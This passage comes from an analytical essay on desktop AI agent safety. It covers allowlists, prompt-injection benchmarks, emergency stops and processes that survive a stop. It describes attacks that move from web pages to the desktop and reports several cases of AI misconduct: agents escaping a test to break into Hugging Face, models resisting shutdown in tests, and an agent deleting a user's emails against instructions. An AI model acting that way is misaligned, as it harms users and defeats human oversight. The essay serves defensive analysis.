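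Hardy's remedy was capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The Tymshare user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and couldn't have given it one for the billing file without already having access to that file. Modern Macs similarly let a restricted program open only the files that the user picks. But if an agent picks the files, the choice no longer shows what the user wanted. Retrofitting capabilities to ordinary desktop software would also be a huge job, since most mail and spreadsheet programs are built to act with much of the user's authority.

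### Programs that open onto everything else

Some programs can reach so much of the computer that approving one is close to approving access to all of it. File managers and terminals are the clearest examples.

A browser's reach is less obvious because much of it lies outside the computer. If the user has signed in to a bank, a shop and a company's payroll system, an allowlist that names only the browser gives the agent access to all three. OpenAI tells users that websites may treat Codex's clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's own account.

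System Settings also has a wide reach, since it can change how other programs behave. jxnl.co's *three ways codex can use a computer* (2026) lists it among the programs Codex can operate, along with iPhone Mirroring, which shows the user's phone in a window on the Mac. A user who approves iPhone Mirroring may be giving the agent access to most of what is on the phone, including messages and perhaps a banking app, none of which appears on the Mac's allowlist.

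A browser is too broad to cover with one approval, but a vendor can limit what an agent reaches through it without removing the program. The browser pane in Anthropic's desktop app has a separate profile with none of the user's saved logins or history, so the user is signed out of every site there until somebody signs in. Copilot Studio lets customers allowlist websites as well as programs.

### Shared files and the clipboard

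Programs can affect each other through shared resources such as the clipboard. OpenAI says that Codex can interact with the clipboard while it works in an approved program. If the user has just copied a password, the agent could paste it into an approved spreadsheet program without opening the password manager.

A file that an agent has worked on can still have effects after the agent's access to the application expires. The spreadsheet of totals, for example, may go to an accountant next week or into a payment system that uses its figures without checking them.

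A file can also carry instructions to a later agent. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) presents 486 test cases in which hostile content from one session could influence another, even though the user's new request was harmless. The cases covered shopping, travel and finance, and the hostile content persisted in places such as the agent's memory and its working files. If an agent saves a supplier's note beside the totals on Tuesday, an agent that opens the workbook on Friday will read the note too, even if Tuesday's approval expired when that session ended.

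An application allowlist can let a spreadsheet program open files, but it doesn't record where those files came from. Seip and colleagues do track file origins, so SA-CUA treats a file from the internet as untrusted but can show the planner a file that the user created.

### Other routes beside the screen

Everything so far assumes that the agent acts only through the screen, but Claude and Codex can both also act in other ways. If *C* is the set of connectors, commands and browser tools an agent can use, its full reach is *R*(*A* ∪ *C*). A short allowlist therefore does little to limit the agent's reach if *C* is large.

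A user who doesn't want Claude to have access to the company's Slack messages might add the Slack program to the denied list. But if the user has also connected Slack on the separate settings page for connectors, Claude still has a direct link to the service. To keep Claude out of Slack, the user has to check both the denied list and the connector settings.

Under Anthropic's rules, Claude can only look at a browser when it uses screen control. Through the Claude in Chrome extension, it can act on web pages using the logins in the user's own browser. The view-only limit doesn't apply to the extension, which has separate site approvals.

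One session can also act through another. In the Code tab of Anthropic's desktop app, Claude can send a message from one session to another that may have different approvals. The receiving session keeps its own permissions, and the software labels the message with the session that sent it. The label addresses Hardy's confused deputy problem fairly directly, because the receiving session, which is the deputy here, can see where the request came from.

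OpenAI's Codex also has separate settings for file edits and shell commands. In April 2026, OpenAI added background screen control and more than 90 plugins to Codex, including ones for GitLab, CircleCI and Microsoft tools, according to Help Net Security's *Codex can now operate between apps. Where are the boundaries?* Plugins may be safer than using the same services through the screen, since their actions are easier to check, but somebody reviewing only the application list would miss them.

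### What an earlier benchmark suggests

If application boundaries matched harm well, an allowlist would have prevented most of the damage in tests of desktop agents. *RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) allows a check across a broad set of risks, since it ran ten models on 492 risky tasks in a virtual machine. The danger came from the environment, such as a phishing email, in 254 tasks and from the user's own request in the other 238.

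A set of rules checked whether the agent completed the harmful step, for example by looking for a dangerous download or command. A second model, such as GPT-4o, judged from the agent's reasoning and actions whether it had intended to take that step. On average, the agents intended it in 84.9% of tasks and completed it in 59.6%. (The paper also says that 64.6% of agents with a harmful intention failed to complete it, which can't be true of the same runs as those two averages.)

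These figures are out of date, because the models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which companies have since replaced several times. Yang and colleagues also chose tasks that often triggered the risk and made some risks easier to trigger, so the rates don't estimate how often an agent would cause harm in ordinary use. The categories are still useful because phishing emails and dangerous commands still exist.

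The agents had no application allowlist. The table below estimates what effect one would have had if it had allowed only the programs each task needed. The task counts come from the paper, and the last column is a judgement based on the paper's descriptions of the risks.

| Risk | Tasks | Likely effect of a list |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites, pop-ups, CAPTCHA tests, fake logins, unsafe downloads, harmful social media posts | 223 | Little, because the task needs the browser |
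| Misuse of office or media software, malicious code, privacy leaks | 134 | Little, because the harm happens in an approved program |
| Phishing emails, misleading text on the screen, bad instructions in files | 105 | Some, if the next harmful step needs another program |
| Harmful operating system commands | 30 | Prevents them if the terminal isn't on the list |

An allowlist would clearly have helped with the tasks in the last row, about 6% of the total. Adding every task in the row above gives an upper estimate of 27%. The true figure could be higher if some of the pop-ups and fake logins opened in separate programs. It could also be lower, because a user who asks for a dangerous command would probably approve the terminal too. An employer's list, or OpenAI's fixed ban on operating terminals, would help more in that case.

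Anthropic's view-only tier for browsers would do better in this table than a plain allowlist, because an agent that can't click in a browser can't click on a pop-up there. But it also couldn't finish most of those tasks through the screen, so Claude would switch to its browser tools, and the outcome would depend on the checks in those tools.

### Attacks that move between programs

*RiOSWorld* mostly tests whether an agent falls for a danger, not how far the danger spreads. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) built attacks that start on a web page and do damage on the computer. They combined 9 harmless goals, such as installing software, with 24 harmful ones and four variations in wording to make 864 examples. The attacker could write only where an ordinary user could, in a forum post, a chat message or a shared file.

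Some attacks tried to damage the computer's files or stop its services. Others tried to copy a private file and send it out through a website, so the attack went from the web to the desktop and back.

Later versions of the paper added newer models, which had to do the whole task from the beginning. With Claude Opus 4.5, the attack succeeded in 38 of 46 runs, or 83%. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 reached the page containing the attack in all 50 examples, recognised the attack in 25 and carried it out in the other 25. Less capable agents sometimes avoided the attack because they never found that page.

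Liao and colleagues picked those 50 examples because they had worked best against earlier agents, so 50% is far above the rate for a typical attack. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, which may resist attacks better.

These results are weaker evidence against application lists than they seem. Installing software from instructions on a web page takes a browser and usually a terminal, so a list for that job would have to include both, and the attack would move from one approved program to another. The invoice job needs neither. If an email told the agent to delete a system folder, the agent would have no obvious way to do it through the screen with only two approved office programs. A list can therefore offer decent protection for a narrow office job but almost none for setting up a software project.

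More recent work has mostly moved to boundaries finer than the application. Seip and colleagues tested SA-CUA with Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, on an adapted version of the *RedTeamCUA* tasks. SA-CUA completed 86.2% of the tasks and no attack succeeded, while an earlier design that kept the planning model from seeing the screen completed 18.5%. The user must first supply a list of trusted websites and email contacts, so this approach replaces the application allowlist with a list closer to the source of the danger.

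*Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) describes CSAgent, which allows or blocks an agent's action depending on the situation. Attacks succeeded 0.64% of the time on average across the paper's benchmarks. On two of them, the first set of policies let some attacks through, and CSAgent blocked them all after another round of revision. Revising policies this way is reasonable, but the later result doesn't show how CSAgent would handle attacks that nobody had tried yet.

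Xu's benchmark of 50 scenarios includes tests that don't need an attacker to alter what the agent reads. In these, the screen changes just before the agent acts, so that an email goes to a different recipient or the agent uploads a private document instead of a public one. In both cases, the agent may never leave the program it was supposed to use.

### Why supporters still want the list

Supporters of allowlists can accept all five gaps and still argue that *R*(*A*) makes a list look weaker than it is. Outside the approved programs, the agent can usually take only one step, and it can't see the result. It can cause Chrome to open, but it can't see the page or click on it. In Copilot Studio, the agent can open Bing but can't use it. An agent with no list could keep using either one indefinitely.

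Access tiers remove some of the arrows, for example by stopping the agent from writing messages in the mail program. Making a program view-only removes nearly every arrow that starts there. A shorter allowlist also helps, and Anthropic shows extra warnings for the programs that make the most difference when left out. The invoice user can avoid approving a file manager by opening the right spreadsheet before the agent starts.

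The argument is strongest for accidents. An agent that clicks in the wrong place isn't looking for a route to the tax records, so it matters little that a long route exists. If the tax program isn't on the list, the harness refuses the stray click, which prevents that kind of accident. The programs in *A* therefore matter most for accidents. An attacker does look for a route and needs only one, so critics concerned about attacks are right to worry about the whole of *R*(*A*).

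But many accidents happen in programs the job needs. More capable systems may not fix this by themselves. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), which studied harm from harmless requests, found that systems of several cooperating agents did better on ordinary desktop tasks without becoming correspondingly safer. An allowlist therefore prevents accidents only in the programs it excludes, and nobody has good figures for what share of accidents that is.

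### The test that would settle it

Running the same tasks and attacks with and without an application allowlist would test this directly, but *RiOSWorld* and *RedTeamCUA* didn't include that comparison. The nearest result is for coding agents. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) reports that a defence combining lists of allowed programs and hosts with a command sandbox blocked 8 of 74 attacks. Desktop programs are different enough that the share blocked could be much higher or lower.

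*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested attacks on a Windows 11 computer with and without fixed rules that checked each action first. The rules reduced the attack success rate from 98.3% to 43.6%. The paper also reported how many harmless tasks were completed in each condition, since a defence that blocks everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The same design would work for an application allowlist, although these rules were not one.

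A desktop version needs at least three settings: no allowlist, an allowlist of only the programs the task requires, and that same allowlist with a file manager added. The third would show whether the growth in *R*(*A*) matters in practice. Connectors and shell commands should be off at first, then on. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether the allowlist had failed or the agent had bypassed it by a permitted route.

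The tasks should include accidents as well as attacks. OS-Harm has 150 desktop tasks covering harmful requests, prompt injection and harm that the agent causes unprompted. *ORBIT* (2026) adapts these tasks for groups of agents, and has a version with separate agents for email, browsing, documents and code. That version would be a good way to test whether one agent can act as a confused deputy for another when each can use only its own programs.

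For every harmful result, the researchers would record whether the damage was inside *A*, elsewhere in *R*(*A*), or outside it altogether. If *h*₀ is the rate of harm without a list and *h*₁ the rate with one, the share of harm that the list prevents is

1 − *h*₁ / *h*₀

If that share were near zero and nearly all the remaining damage were inside *A*, the critics would be right that an application is the wrong unit. If the share were large for accidents but small for attacks, that would support keeping allowlists but relying on something else against attackers.

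Researchers would need only about 385 independent runs in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harm from 50% to 40% at the 5% significance level. *RedTeamCUA* already has more than twice that many examples, although researchers would have to replace some of its installation and setup tasks with ordinary office jobs like the thirty invoices.

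## Can a person stop the agent in time?

An emergency stop can prevent only the damage that would happen after someone presses it. Supporters and critics disagree mainly about how the user will behave. Supporters assume the user will watch the agent and react within seconds. Critics reply that few people will watch a desktop agent for long, since the point of having one is to do something else, and that an agent can do a lot before an absent user notices.

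### How far the agent gets

A simple estimate separates the delays:

*N* = *r* × (t_notice + t_decide + t_press + t_halt)

Here *r* is the number of actions the agent performs per second, and *N* is the number it completes between its first wrong action and the halt. The user needs time to see that something is wrong, decide to stop the agent, and reach and press the control. The harness then needs time to halt.

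The rate of actions varies between products. An agent that takes one action per screenshot and needs 6.5 seconds for each, the average Xu measured, performs about 0.15 actions a second. If each reply contains four or five actions, as in OSWorld 2.0, and takes no longer, the rate is closer to 0.7. The table assumes 0.5, or one action every two seconds. All its figures are illustrative guesses.

| Delay | Watching the agent | Working in another window | Away from the computer |
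|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 s | 60 s | 1,200 s (20 min) |
| Decide | 2 s | 4 s | 10 s |
| Press | 1 s | 5 s | 25 s |
| Halt | 1 s | 1 s | 5 s |
| Total | 7 s | 70 s | 1,240 s |
| Actions completed, *N* | 3 or 4 | 35 | 620 |

If the invoice job takes five actions per invoice, all thirty invoices need 150 actions, which take five minutes at this rate. A user who is watching has one row to check, while a user working in another window may find seven wrong totals. A user who comes back after 20 minutes is too late to stop the agent, because it finished 15 minutes earlier.

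Unless the user is watching, most of the time it takes to stop an agent is spent noticing that it needs to be stopped. If a vendor made the halt instantaneous, the agent of an absent user would take two or three fewer actions out of 620.

The 60 seconds in the middle column correspond to a glance every two minutes. If the user looks every *T* seconds and a mistake starts at a random moment, the average wait until the next look is *T*/2. But the user may look at the spreadsheet and miss the wrong totals. If each glance reveals the mistake with probability *p*, the average wait becomes

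*T* × (1/*p* − 1/2)

With a glance every two minutes and a one-in-four chance of spotting the problem each time, that is seven minutes, or 210 actions.

### When one action is too many

*N* counts actions regardless of what they do. One email that gives a supplier another supplier's bank details is worse than thirty-five wrong entries in a spreadsheet, and the user can correct the entries but can't take back the email.

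Suppose that 1% of the agent's actions are irreversible and harmful, and that they occur independently. The chance of at least one such action among *N* is 1 − 0.99ᴺ. This chance is about 3% for a user who is watching, 30% for one who is in another window, and over 99% for one who is away during a long job. Real mistakes probably cluster, because an agent that has misunderstood its task tends to keep acting on that misunderstanding.

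If the first wrong action is irreversible, the user has to stop the agent before that action. This works only if the warning time, from the first visible sign to the action, is longer than the four delays combined. An agent that opens a reply, types the text and clicks Send in three separate steps might give 13 seconds of warning, which is enough for a user with a total delay of seven seconds. If the model puts all three actions in one response, the warning may shrink to about a second, which is too short even for an attentive user.

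A confirmation prompt removes the need to react quickly because the harness waits until the person answers. Holding each outgoing message for half a minute would also help by giving the person more time to stop it.

### Products that let the user leave

Vendors increasingly build agents for users who aren't watching. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says an automatic check replaces permission prompts partly because frequent prompts prevent a user from starting a large task and walking away.

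Screen control is moving toward unattended use. Claude works in background windows by default on recent Macs, and Anthropic says on its help page that Claude keeps working while the user steps away, as long as the computer is on. On the same page, Anthropic advises users to monitor Claude's work, especially early on, which is hard to do while away from the computer.

A user who sends Claude tasks from a phone through Dispatch is less likely to be watching the screen. When Dispatch starts a coding session, Anthropic sends a push notification once the session finishes or needs approval. An agent doing the wrong thing in an approved application may run for a long time without finishing or needing approval. Application approvals expire after 30 minutes, which eventually brings the user back, but an agent taking one action every two seconds could complete 900 actions before then.

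Users also divide their attention between agents. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who opens three or four coding sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to. If he checked four sessions in turn, the time between checks on each would be four times as long as with a single session.

Codex's locked use lets it work on a Mac whose screen has locked. Somebody sitting at the Mac can't see a mistake because the displays are covered, but can relock the Mac almost instantly by touching any key. The user, who started the task from a connected device, has to notice trouble on that device. OpenAI tells users to stay present when a task involves account, payment or credential settings, so users who follow this advice won't rely on locked use for the tasks where a mistake would do the most harm.

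In the Code tab of Anthropic's desktop app, Claude can't use the tool for messaging other sessions when it runs in a session nobody is watching, such as a scheduled task. A vendor could apply the same idea to screen control, for example by letting an unattended agent read mail but not send it.

### Whether people notice what is in front of them

A user sitting at the screen can still miss a mistake. Most of the evidence comes from permission prompts. People who answer too many of them develop approval fatigue, meaning they stop paying close attention to what they approve. In its first account of auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

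Neither figure proves that people are careless. If 97% of prompts concern harmless commands, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read some things properly, although people also reject plans because they prefer a different one.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

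Anthropic published this study to explain why it was replacing the prompts, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people may take more care with their own files. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% within a session is consistent with approval fatigue, and users would have to be far more motivated than the testers to turn 13.6% into good protection.

It isn't clear how these results apply to an emergency stop. Responding to a prompt is easier in one way, because the prompt shows the user the action and nothing happens until they answer. To use the stop, a person has to notice the problem unaided while the agent keeps working. But it is easier to recognise a problem when messages vanish from an inbox than when reading a line of code.

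People who stop approving each step may still supervise the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of how customers use its agents. New users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users grant more freedom as they gain experience. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupt more often when something seems unusual. The Decoder says they don't intervene much more often, so the increase may be small. This is decent support for an emergency stop, which depends on users interrupting when something looks wrong. However, the study covers programmers using a coding tool, and it found that the longest sessions now run for more than 40 minutes.

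Approval prompts are becoming rarer. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans from August 14, 2026, and said on October 22 that most of its other apps would follow the next week. The experiment makes that change look sensible, but even a prompt that users approve without reading brings them back to the screen for a moment, and they might see something else wrong. Without those interruptions, users could take longer to notice a problem.

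### The researcher who ran to her computer

In the best-known failure to stop an agent, the user saw the problem almost at once. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her explanation that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. The software compressed earlier parts of the conversation to make room, and her instruction to wait was lost in the process.

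The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* describes screenshots in which the agent proposed to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its list of messages to keep. Yue objected, but it went ahead. Her further typed orders to stop had no effect. She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini, where she killed all the processes. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

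Yue seems to have noticed the problem and decided to stop the agent very quickly. She spent most of the delay trying to reach a control that worked, because the messages she sent from her phone weren't stopping the agent and she was away from the computer. The number of actions is also a poor measure of the damage here, since an agent that trashes messages in bulk can remove hundreds in one action.

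OpenClaw may already have had a working stop command. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* says that readers told Yue a plain "stop" message is hard-coded into the program. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* points out that her screenshots show several variations on the command but never the word by itself. Someone replying on X added that she would have had to say it more than once if several tasks were queued. If that is right, the control was badly suited to an emergency, because a frightened person shouldn't have to remember the exact wording or count the tasks in a queue.

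The story comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer raises the possibility that it didn't happen. Yue called the incident a rookie mistake and said she had become overconfident after weeks without trouble. Other users will probably become overconfident in the same way.

With a stop button on her phone, she would not have had to run. Hale (2026) reports in *OpenClaw reveals iOS and Android mobile apps at last* that OpenClaw had released apps for controlling agents remotely by the end of June, though early reviews were poor. A stop button on the phone would have to halt the harness directly, and it would still work only while the phone was connected.

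### What a study of incidents adds

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor, tried to count how often people stop AI systems in time, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. Perez examined 1,400 incidents and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. The study bears on timing because a company that withdrew its system after the harm was complete didn't count as having stopped it.

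| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody or something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority | 506 | 42% |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 | 10% |

About 80% of the incidents had no stop. Automatic cutoffs inside the system made only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies, regulators, courts and service providers made the rest.

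The pattern was different for agentic systems, which Perez defines as those that pursue an objective over several steps with limited supervision. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was technical in 30 cases and legal in five. Only six of the 30 involved software agents, which is too few to say much about desktop agents, and most of the others involved vehicles or robots.

The rest of the study also has limited relevance, and the 80% is not a failure rate for stop buttons. The incidents cover AI harm in general, including deepfakes, defamation and biased scoring, and an "available" stop could be a regulator's power as well as a button. The database also collects things that went wrong, and a user who presses Esc before anything serious happens is unlikely to report it.

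Two language models, Claude and Codex, first coded the incidents independently. They agreed in about 80% of the retained incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled the disagreements with a procedure fixed in advance and personally decided those that involved agentic systems or physical harm. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. The overall no-stop figure is therefore more reliable than the split between unused and missing stops.

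Perez also describes an accident for which the estimate of *N* would work poorly. In February 2026, a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee halted the escalator. He died ten days later. At least some riders had noticed him, because two briefly tried to pull him free. A clear view of the problem and a button within reach weren't enough. A desktop agent's owner should find it easier to act because the agent is theirs, but a colleague who walks past and sees it deleting messages might hesitate.

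### Software that presses stop

Many of these delays disappear if software can trigger the stop itself. Critics of human supervision favour several such triggers, each limiting a different kind of damage.

A step limit makes the harness pause after a fixed number of actions, *L*, until the user checks the work. The damage then can't exceed *L* actions, however long the user is away:

*N* = min(*L*, *r* × total delay)

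With a limit of 50, the agent would take 50 actions while the user is away instead of 620. The harness would pause twice during the invoice job and nine times during a task of 482 tool calls, the average for the best agent on OSWorld 2.0. Each pause adds a prompt that the user may learn to click through, so a very low limit would bring back approval fatigue.

A spending cap stops the agent once it has spent a set amount of money. It works well against repeated purchases or a runaway bill for the model, but doesn't help with a wrong total.

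A watchdog is a separate program that checks for signs of trouble, such as more than 20 deletions in a minute. One that monitored changes to the mailbox might have halted Yue's agent within seconds, but one that counted only clicks could have missed a single command that trashed everything. Anthropic's auto mode has a similar trigger, a limit on repeated blocks. If Claude reaches that limit while running in a mode with no way to ask a person, the software ends the process, which is a good default for unattended work.

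The harness could also require the user to confirm regularly that they are present, such as by pressing a key every five minutes, and halt if they don't. But at the rate assumed earlier, the agent could finish the entire invoice job in five minutes, and a person can press a key without looking at the agent.

The main objection to triggers is that somebody has to decide in advance what sets them off, whereas a person can stop the agent on a hunch. Anthropic's classifier was far better than its testers at catching clearly dangerous commands, but the guardrail in OSGuard barely reduced the damage on desktop tasks with hidden hazards. Triggers can probably replace the person watching when the problem is quantity, such as too many deletions or too much spending, but there is much less reason to trust them to catch a plausible email to the wrong supplier.

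False alarms also cause longer delays when nobody is there. A user at the desk can reset the agent in seconds, but if a trigger halts it just after the user leaves for the afternoon, the job waits until they return. Vendors will be tempted to loosen the triggers for this reason, even though unattended agents need them most.

Based on current evidence, a user who plans to leave during the invoice job should want a step limit and a block on sending mail. The emergency stop is still worth having, but it can't be the main protection for someone who isn't there.

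### Timing real users

Most of this argument rests on guesses about how quickly people react, which timed trials could replace. Anthropic's experiment shows that a company can recruit enough people for such trials, but it tested whether they refused a command and did not measure how quickly they stopped a running agent.

A useful trial would give people ordinary office tasks in a realistic copy of a mailbox, with outgoing messages sent to a dummy server. Participants would watch the agent, work in another window or supervise from a phone. At a random point, the agent would make a mistake. The researchers would record each of the four delays, the number of actions the agent completed, and whether the stop came before the first irreversible action. Some sessions should contain no mistake, so the researchers can count needless stops. About 100 people in each setting would be enough to estimate,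 to within roughly ten percentage points, the share who stop the agent in time.

The trial should run for several weeks, because Yue became overconfident after weeks of good results, and a single laboratory session would make people look more vigilant than they are. It should also repeat each setting with automatic triggers on. If the triggers prevented nearly as much damage with nobody watching as with someone watching, the critics would be right that software can replace the watcher.

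Tests also need to include different kinds of mistakes. People might stop an agent within seconds when messages start disappearing but never notice that it is copying the wrong totals. Averaging the two results would hide this difference, and the invoice user needs to know which mistakes they can expect to catch.

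## What continues after the stop?

A working emergency stop keeps the harness from starting anything new, but supporters and critics disagree about whether this ends the damage. Supporters point out that a desktop agent acts through its harness, so it can't click or type once the harness halts. Critics reply that an agent can start a script, a weekly task or a second agent that runs without it, and that these may continue after the screen shows that the agent has stopped.

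What continues after the stop depends mostly on how the agent works. Very little can continue if the agent has only clicked and typed in a mail program and a spreadsheet, but a lot can continue if it is also able to run commands, schedule tasks or work in the cloud.

Let *W* be everything the agent's run has started, whether directly or through something else it started. A stop is complete when nothing in *W* is still running, waiting to run or able to restart:

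active(*W*) = ∅

A stop can end all of the agent's activity and still leave harm from actions it had already finished, such as sending an email. The user needs to know whether anything is still running or whether they only have to deal with the effects of those finished actions.

### What can outlast a stop

| What remains | Example from the invoice job | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| In-flight action | A click on Send that the mail program has already received | The receiving program's own cancel or undo button, if it has one |
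| Child process | A script that moves emails between folders | The harness or the operating system kills the script |
| Scheduled job | A check for new invoices every Monday | Somebody deletes or suspends the schedule |
| Helper agent | A second agent that reads the attachments | The harness stops every helper in the run |
| Cloud session | An agent working on the vendor's server | The vendor's stop control, or withdrawal of the session's logins |
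| Delivered effect | An email in a supplier's inbox | No stop can end it, so the user has to correct it |

The harness can't withdraw a click once the operating system has delivered it, and the click may start a longer task, such as copying a large folder. The file manager's Cancel button can stop the copying, and some mail programs hold each outgoing message for a few seconds so that the user can take it back. The agent's stop key doesn't operate either control.

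A child process, a program that another program has started, can keep running after its parent stops. A harness usually ends child processes by asking the operating system to kill their process group, a set of related programs that the system can end together. Some programs leave the group to keep working in the background, so the harness also needs its own list of everything it has started.

### The command that ran to the end

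Joshi tested this on his own harness. He started a command that took 30 seconds and pressed Ctrl+C after four. The harness immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and made its intended change. The harness waited for it to finish and exited after about 30 seconds with code 0, which normally means success. The same thing happened in all three trials.

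If that command had been moving emails out of an inbox at one per second, it would have moved 4 before the user pressed stop and 26 afterwards.

The stop did halt the model, because the harness sent it no further requests. In the one trial where the stop came while the model's reply was still arriving, it also took effect immediately. A developer who checked only for new requests would have concluded that this harness's stop worked.

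The false report could do more harm than the extra 26 seconds. The user may believe it and start repairing the inbox while the script is still changing it. If the model receives the same report after a restart, it may run the command again to finish a job that is already done.

Joshi found a similar fault with time limits. His harness reported that a command with a three-second limit had timed out, but the command finished anyway and held up the agent for 45 seconds. He ran that test only once. An automatic trigger, which some critics prefer to a person with a stop button, would also leave the command running if it halted the agent in the same faulty way.

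Killing the whole harness worked better. When Joshi did that four seconds into a 30-second command, the command also stopped in all three trials. In other harnesses, however, he saw commands keep running after a crash. The tests on his own harness all used its one-shot mode, which carries out a single task and exits, so they don't show what happens in its ordinary window or in other products.

### Work that starts again later

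A scheduled task is easy to forget because it isn't running when the user presses stop. Suppose the agent has set up a check for new invoices every Monday, and the user stops it on Tuesday for putting totals in the wrong column. Unless somebody suspends the schedule, the agent could make the same mistake the following Monday.

Waiting work can have the same effect. If the agent reaches a usage limit, the harness may hold the job until the limit resets hours later. Joshi warns that the message announcing the reset can then start work with the authority of a user who has left. He also wants messages that a user types during a run to survive a restart. This is normally useful, but after an emergency stop the harness should hold a queued request such as "now do last month's invoices" until the user resets the agent.

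A restart can also revive the stopped job itself, as in Joshi's case of the leftover crash marker.

A stop needs to cover helper agents and any programs they have started, just as it covers the main agent. In one of Joshi's corner cases, a helper stops correctly but a command it started earlier keeps running. He would let older background work continue after an ordinary stop, which makes sense if the user only wants to correct the current step. An emergency stop should probably halt everything by default, because a frightened user can't be expected to remember which job started which program.

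For a cloud session, the vendor has to end the work on its own server. Anthropic's Cowork runs in the cloud by default, so closing the laptop may disconnect the user without stopping the agent. The product should show "stop requested" until the server confirms the halt, then "stopped".

### Where a stop can act

Perez identifies six sites where someone can interrupt a running agent. At each one, something can continue after the interruption. In the table, "deployer" means the person or company that puts the agent to use.

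| Where the stop acts | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions the model has already issued | Model provider |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent's program, which may retry or use another route | Deployer |
| The server that runs the agent's program | A new copy of the program on another server | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The servers that run the model | The agent's program, with requests to tools already under way | Model provider |
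| The processors under the model | Chips already in use, because export controls cover buying them and not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The electricity supply | Effects outside the machine, possibly with damaged logs | Utility or data centre |

Perez stresses that a stop at any of these sites doesn't undo what the agent has already done elsewhere, such as sending messages, placing orders or changing records. The list of sites isn't exhaustive, and its order isn't a recommended shutdown sequence.

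When a desktop agent runs on the user's own computer, the user controls the agent's program and its tool connections. They can close the program, disconnect the network or switch the machine off. In a cloud session, the vendor controls nearly everything, and the user depends on whatever stop control the vendor supplies.

An organisation affected by an agent's actions can sometimes stop the agent too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The agents had also been communicating through a shared software store, which Perez treats as another place to interrupt them. For the invoice user, a bank might hold an unusual payment.

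Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in contrived tests, so a stop must not depend on the model's cooperation. Models can also be too willing to stop. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger told it to. Building the stop into the harness avoids both problems, as long as the harness checks who sent any external command.

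### How a stop can leave a job half done

Suppose the user has also asked the agent to move each email to a Done folder after copying its total. Each invoice then takes two steps in two programs, and the user may press stop between them.

If the agent copies the total first, a stop can leave the thirteenth invoice in the spreadsheet while its email is still in the inbox. An agent that later works through the inbox will enter the invoice a second time. If the agent moves the email first, a stop can leave the email in the Done folder before the total reaches the spreadsheet, and a restarted agent won't look for it.

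It's better to copy the total first, because a duplicate row is easier to spot than a missing one. It's better still to record each invoice number, so that an agent repeating the step can check whether the row already exists and avoid adding a duplicate.

In an emergency stop, the harness should halt without finishing the current invoice, since the next step may be the one the user wants to prevent. This may leave the invoice partly processed, so the harness has to make any unfinished work easy to find. For an ordinary pause, it could avoid the problem by finishing the invoice before it halts.

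This problem is harder in chemical plants. Perez explains that operators can't just cut the power, because the running process may be keeping heat and pressure under control. Instead, they shut the plant down in a fixed order until it reaches a defined safe state. Perez argues that a clean stop for an AI agent must similarly deal with each scheduled task it leaves behind and each instruction it has already sent, one after another.

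For a desktop agent, a sensible order would be:

1. Block new actions and new requests to the model, and release any button or key the agent is holding.
2. Stop the helpers, then the programs that the agent and its helpers started. Stopping the helpers first keeps them from starting more programs.
3. Suspend schedules, retries and queued messages.
4. Withdraw the agent's approvals and logins.
5. Show the user what finished, what never started and what is uncertain.

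The harness should save the record of the stop when the stop begins, in case the harness crashes partway through. The job is in a safe state if nothing is still active and the user has an accurate list of everything left half done.

### What recovery needs

Stopping an agent is fairly common. In about three weeks of one person's use, Joshi's logs recorded 40 turns that the person stopped and 320 that ran to completion. Most of those stops were probably not emergencies, but a tedious recovery after each one would still be a regular nuisance.

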